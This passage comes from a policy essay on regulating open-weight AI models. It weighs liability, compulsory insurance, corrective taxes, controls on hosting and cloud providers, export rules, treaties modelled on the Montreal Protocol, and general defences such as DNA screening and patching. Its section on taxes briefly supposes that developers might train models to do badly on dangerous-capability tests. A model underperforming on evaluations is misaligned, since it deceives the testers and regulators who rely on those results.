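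MacCarthy also replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models. They can, but the comparison is weak because a company that hosts its own model can repair it or close the user's account. A better reply is that open-weight models are still worth testing even though their safeguards are easy to remove, but testers should measure what a model does after someone has removed its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

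People who disagree about whether to restrict open-weight models largely agree that models should be tested. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, opposed a ban on open weights but supported mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. AI Frontiers, which argues for allowing open models by default, would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release.

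A rule requiring a licence to publish model weights might face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends including speech protections in any licensing system.

### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. If courts made developers pay for all the harm their releases added, χ in Commey's formula would be 1, and a developer would weigh other people's losses as heavily as its own.

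The actual share would be much smaller. Suppose victims can trace 40% of the harm to a particular model, courts hold the developer responsible in half of those cases, and the awards cover half of the victims' losses. The developer then pays 10% of the total (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). Courts could in principle multiply the awards by ten to make up the difference, but a judge would have to know the 10% figure to choose the right multiple.

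Open weights make it harder for victims to prove what caused the harm. A court can demand logs from the developer of a hosted model, but a criminal who runs a downloaded model can delete everything. Even if investigators find the criminal's copy, someone else may have altered it. The original developer can then argue that the alteration caused the harm, and whoever altered the model may be anonymous.

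The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with some of these problems. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable for it. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so an injured patient could sue a developer but the hospital could not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it is unclear how this applies to a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services.

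Even a clear rule has little effect on a company that can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500,000, because it can't lose more than it owns. A safeguard that costs $2 million and halves the risk would cut the expected damage by $5 million but the developer's expected loss by only $250,000, so the developer would have no financial reason to add it.

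AI Frontiers objects to attempts by several US states to make developers liable when other people misuse or modify their models. It argues that this disadvantages open developers, who can't control what happens to their models and have no clear standard of reasonable care to follow. One answer would be to protect a developer from liability if it tested an altered copy of its model before release, published the results and met a defined standard. This would leave some victims without compensation, but it would reward precautions that an open developer can take.

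Liability also addresses only one kind of spillover well. A victim can try to sue the developer whose model the attacker used. Suing a developer would be far harder if its model had helped someone jailbreak a rival's model, or if its lax safeguards had led a rival to cut testing.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance can help when a developer has too little money to pay for the damage. In the example, an insurer covering the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million for the 1% risk. If the insurer halved the premium for adding the $2 million safeguard, the developer would save at least $5 million and would choose to add it. The developer would also pay for the risk before any harm occurred.

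The insurer can offer this discount only if it can tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk. Car insurers do this with records of millions of accidents, but no comparable record exists for attacks that use AI. Insurers also prefer losses that occur independently, but a flaw in a popular open model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once.

The US nuclear industry offers a possible model. Each reactor operator buys ordinary insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, all the operators must contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. This gives every operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. A careful AI developer's rivals have no such incentive. A similar fund for AI would give its members a reason to inspect one another, but membership would be harder to enforce than it is for reactors, which a government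 can refuse to license without insurance, because an uninsured AI developer abroad could still release its model weights online.

### Corrective taxes

A corrective tax would charge a developer for the harm to others whether or not anyone sued. Ideally, the tax would equal the spillover S. In the earlier fraud example, the spillover was 27 frauds. If each cost its victim $10,000, the right tax would be $270,000. Taxing all 100 frauds that investigators traced to the model would instead charge the developer $1 million.

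Nobody can calculate the right tax for a real model, because the harm that would have occurred without it can't be observed. A government could tax something easier to measure, such as revenue, but the tax would have little to do with safety. Suppose two developers each earn $1 billion, and one causes $5 million of uncompensated harm while the other causes $200 million. Under a 5% revenue tax, each would pay $50 million, which is ten times what the first should pay and a quarter of what the second should. Neither could lower its tax by improving its safeguards, and a developer that gave its weights away might pay nothing.

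A fee based on test results would come closer. For example, a developer could pay more if an altered copy of its model did well on tests of dangerous ability. Such a fee could encourage precautions, but it would not measure the harm, so officials would still have to choose the rate without a reliable estimate of the damage. Developers might also train their models to do badly on the tests.

### Companies that control access

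Most people use a model through a company other than its developer, such as a website that shares weights or a cloud provider that rents out computers. Governments can impose legal duties on these companies even when the developer is abroad or unknown.

| Control | What it can stop | What it can't stop once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for sites that share weights | Easy downloads of a banned or altered model | Use of existing copies, and downloads from foreign sites |
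| Customer checks by cloud providers | Anonymous use of rented computers, and some distillation through false accounts | Use on private computers or with a foreign provider |
| Export licences for access to a model | Foreign use of a hosted model | Use of a similar open-weight model |
| Export limits on advanced chips | Some training of new leading models abroad | Use of published models on chips people already have |

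MacCarthy relies on the first two controls to argue that a ban on a dangerous open-weight model could be enforced. Hugging Face and the large cloud providers are subject to US law, so a banned model would become about as hard for ordinary users to find as stolen credit cards. This would probably stop most casual misuse and keep companies from building the model into their products. But a criminal group with its own hardware needs only one copy, and MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities are the main gap.

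Some opponents of export controls also favour checks at these points. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise emphasises cloud services, identity checks and monitoring more than withholding chips. Identity checks would also help against distillation, since the developers accused of copying Claude allegedly used false accounts and resellers. However, Just Security notes in discussing export controls that applying such checks to everyone who downloads an open model would end open access. They would also do little about domestic misuse.

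In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that, under export rules, any foreign person's access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 required a licence. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Foreign Policy In Focus's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. The episode shows that a government can quickly stop the use of a hosted model and win concessions, but with serious disruption to legitimate users. Such an order would not have affected downloaded copies.

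*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that once a model's weights are published, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, because people need them to train models and to run large ones. But smuggling weakens this control. Gomes cites a network that US authorities broke up in 2025 after it had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. He proposes building checks into chips so that they could record or limit dangerous uses wherever the weights went. However, older chips without these checks would remain in use for years.

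*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 US officials were also considering restrictions on Chinese developers. Amodei objected that banning US businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. The ban would mainly protect US developers from competition.

Chinese export rules could have a greater effect. In October the Chinese government published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover models containing restricted technology when these are deployed abroad, but not access to models that a Chinese company hosts. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the best models as a target. China's Commerce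 Ministry had earlier discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, including a possible ban on releasing some models publicly, according to a Reuters report cited by the US think tank CNAS (2026).

If the final rules stopped leading Chinese developers from publishing their best weights, foreigners would have to use hosted versions, which the developers can filter and monitor. By Raschka's figures, open-weight models might then take about six months to match closed ones, up from about three. China aims to protect its technology and national security, but the rules could also better protect people elsewhere from misuse. However, the rules are still a draft and might exempt the models that matter most.

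### Agreements between governments

No court can force a country to join a treaty, so countries need their own reasons to join and stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that environmental agreements tend either to have few members or to achieve little when they rely only on members' self-interest.

Suppose ten countries can each pay 25 for protection that is worth 10 to every country, including itself. If all ten pay, each gains 75. If only three pay, each of them gains 5 and the other seven gain 30 each without paying. A treaty among three countries would hold, because if one left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop. A fourth member would do better to leave, since the other three would continue without it. Nobody would believe an agreement to end the treaty unless all ten took part, because if one left,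 the other nine would still gain 65 each by continuing.

Barrett's later work, including *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), explains how trade measures can change this result. Suppose trade with each other country is worth 4, and members trade only with members. When seven countries have joined, an eighth pays a net cost of 15 for its protection and loses 8 by giving up trade with the two remaining outsiders, but it gains 28 from trade with the members, so it is better off by 5. If only six had joined, a seventh would be worse off by 3 if it joined. A rule that the treaty takes effect only once eight countries have ratified it therefore gets the group past this tipping point, after which the last two also gain by joining.

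The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both measures. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and it restricted members' trade in the chemicals with non-members. Every country eventually joined.

An AI agreement would need fewer members at first than the ozone agreement did, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers. But countries that stayed out could do more damage. A non-member with one permissive, highly capable model can undo the members' protection against every attack that model can support, while a country responsible for 5% of ozone-damaging chemicals can cancel only a small part of the other countries' progress. The agreement should therefore take effect when every country with a developer near the frontier has joined, rather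 than when a fixed number of countries have.

Trade measures would also be harder to enforce. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals, but model weights can cross a border as a free download. Members would instead have to withhold things the outsider still needs, such as chips, cloud computing and paying customers. MacCarthy argues that the US could bargain more effectively with China if it made safety compliance a condition of selling any model in the US market, open or closed, and that exempting open models gives up this leverage. The threat of losing market access would influence a developer before it published a model's weights, but could not make them private again afterwards.

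If the outsider didn't care about trade, members could offer help instead. Rich countries paid for part of the campaign against smallpox in poorer ones because the disease could return from anywhere. For AI, members might offer free safety testing, filters or advice on removing dangerous training data. They would have to choose carefully, because some of this help could also make the outsider's model more capable.

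MacCarthy and Amodei both think the United States and China could cooperate on narrow dangers. MacCarthy points out that the two governments already work together against online child abuse networks and scam centres, and he saw talks planned for September 2026 as a place to start. Amodei thinks an agreement on biological weapons is possible because preventing AI-assisted attacks is in China's interest too. He also says mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective. The two countries might agree more readily to test for a few dangers than to accept limits on their general progress in AI.

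### Defences that work against any model

Society can also make attacks less likely to succeed. If 1,000 people attempt a fraud and 20% succeed, banks that halve the success rate by delaying suspicious payments reduce the number of victims from 200 to 100. Such defenses work equally well whether the attacker uses a jailbroken hosted model, an altered open-weight model or a model from a country that has signed no agreements. AI Frontiers gives other examples, including security companies that fix software flaws and sellers that control access to the ingredients for weapons.

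For cyberattacks, fast repairs matter most, because attackers can work from published fixes, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Suppose 7% of the remaining vulnerable computers install the fix each day. If attackers need ten days to build an attack, about 48% of the computers are still vulnerable when it is ready. If AI cuts the time to one day, 93% are still vulnerable. Automatic updates that reached half of the remaining computers each day would reduce that 93% to 50%. Governments can help by paying for repairs in hospitals and other services that use old systems and can't easily afford to replace them.

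In biology, a model can explain a procedure but can't supply the materials. Many companies that make DNA to order already voluntarily compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. But a customer refused by one company may find another that doesn't screen, so DNA screening is itself close to a weakest-link good, and there is a strong case for a legal minimum. The minimum would apply to a physical product, which is much easier to withhold than a file.

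The US Take It Down Act requires many websites and apps to remove intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps victims whichever model made the image, although people may already have seen or copied it.

The lag between closed and open-weight models helps only if people can complete these defences before it ends. Estimates of the lag for cyber abilities range from about four to seven months, which is long enough to fix and update a widely used program but probably not to replace the equipment in every hospital. Amodei warns that defences against a new biological weapon could take years even in the best case, while an attack might need much less time. Governments therefore need to prepare before a closed model shows a dangerous biological ability. A permissive release at the frontier would eliminate the lag.

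These defences are themselves public goods, so private companies will provide too few of them. They also don't require a government to prove which developer caused the harm, so they are easier to justify on present evidence than a tax or a ban.

### Large firms and foreign models

Critics object that restrictions would favour a few large companies. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models would weaken competition and create single points of failure. It acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. AI Frontiers adds that closed developers can comply with licensing and export rules more easily because they control how people use their models.

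The concern is reasonable, and a rule can partly address it by covering only highly capable models. Amodei supports exempting less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemption should depend on what a model can do rather than on how much its developer earns, since a small company's permissive model can cause as much harm as a large company's. Government funding would make the tests affordable for small developers. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic competes with open models, while many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that run them.

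A second objection is that users would move to foreign models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Just Security similarly argues that shutting down US open-weight development would spread Chinese models instead of slowing Chinese progress.

This objection is strongest against a restriction that applies only to US developers. The best Chinese open-weight model is ahead of the best US one, so keeping the US model private would not have delayed attackers' ability to download an equivalent. It would, however, have taken a useful model away from researchers and businesses.

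MacCarthy proposes applying the same tests to every model in the US market, foreign or domestic. That would remove most of a business's reason to switch to a foreign model, since any that failed the tests would be unavailable too. Individuals could still download the foreign model, so the rule would protect the market better than it protected potential victims. A short test before release would also burden US developers much less than a ban, and defenders could learn about a model's abilities before anyone could download it.
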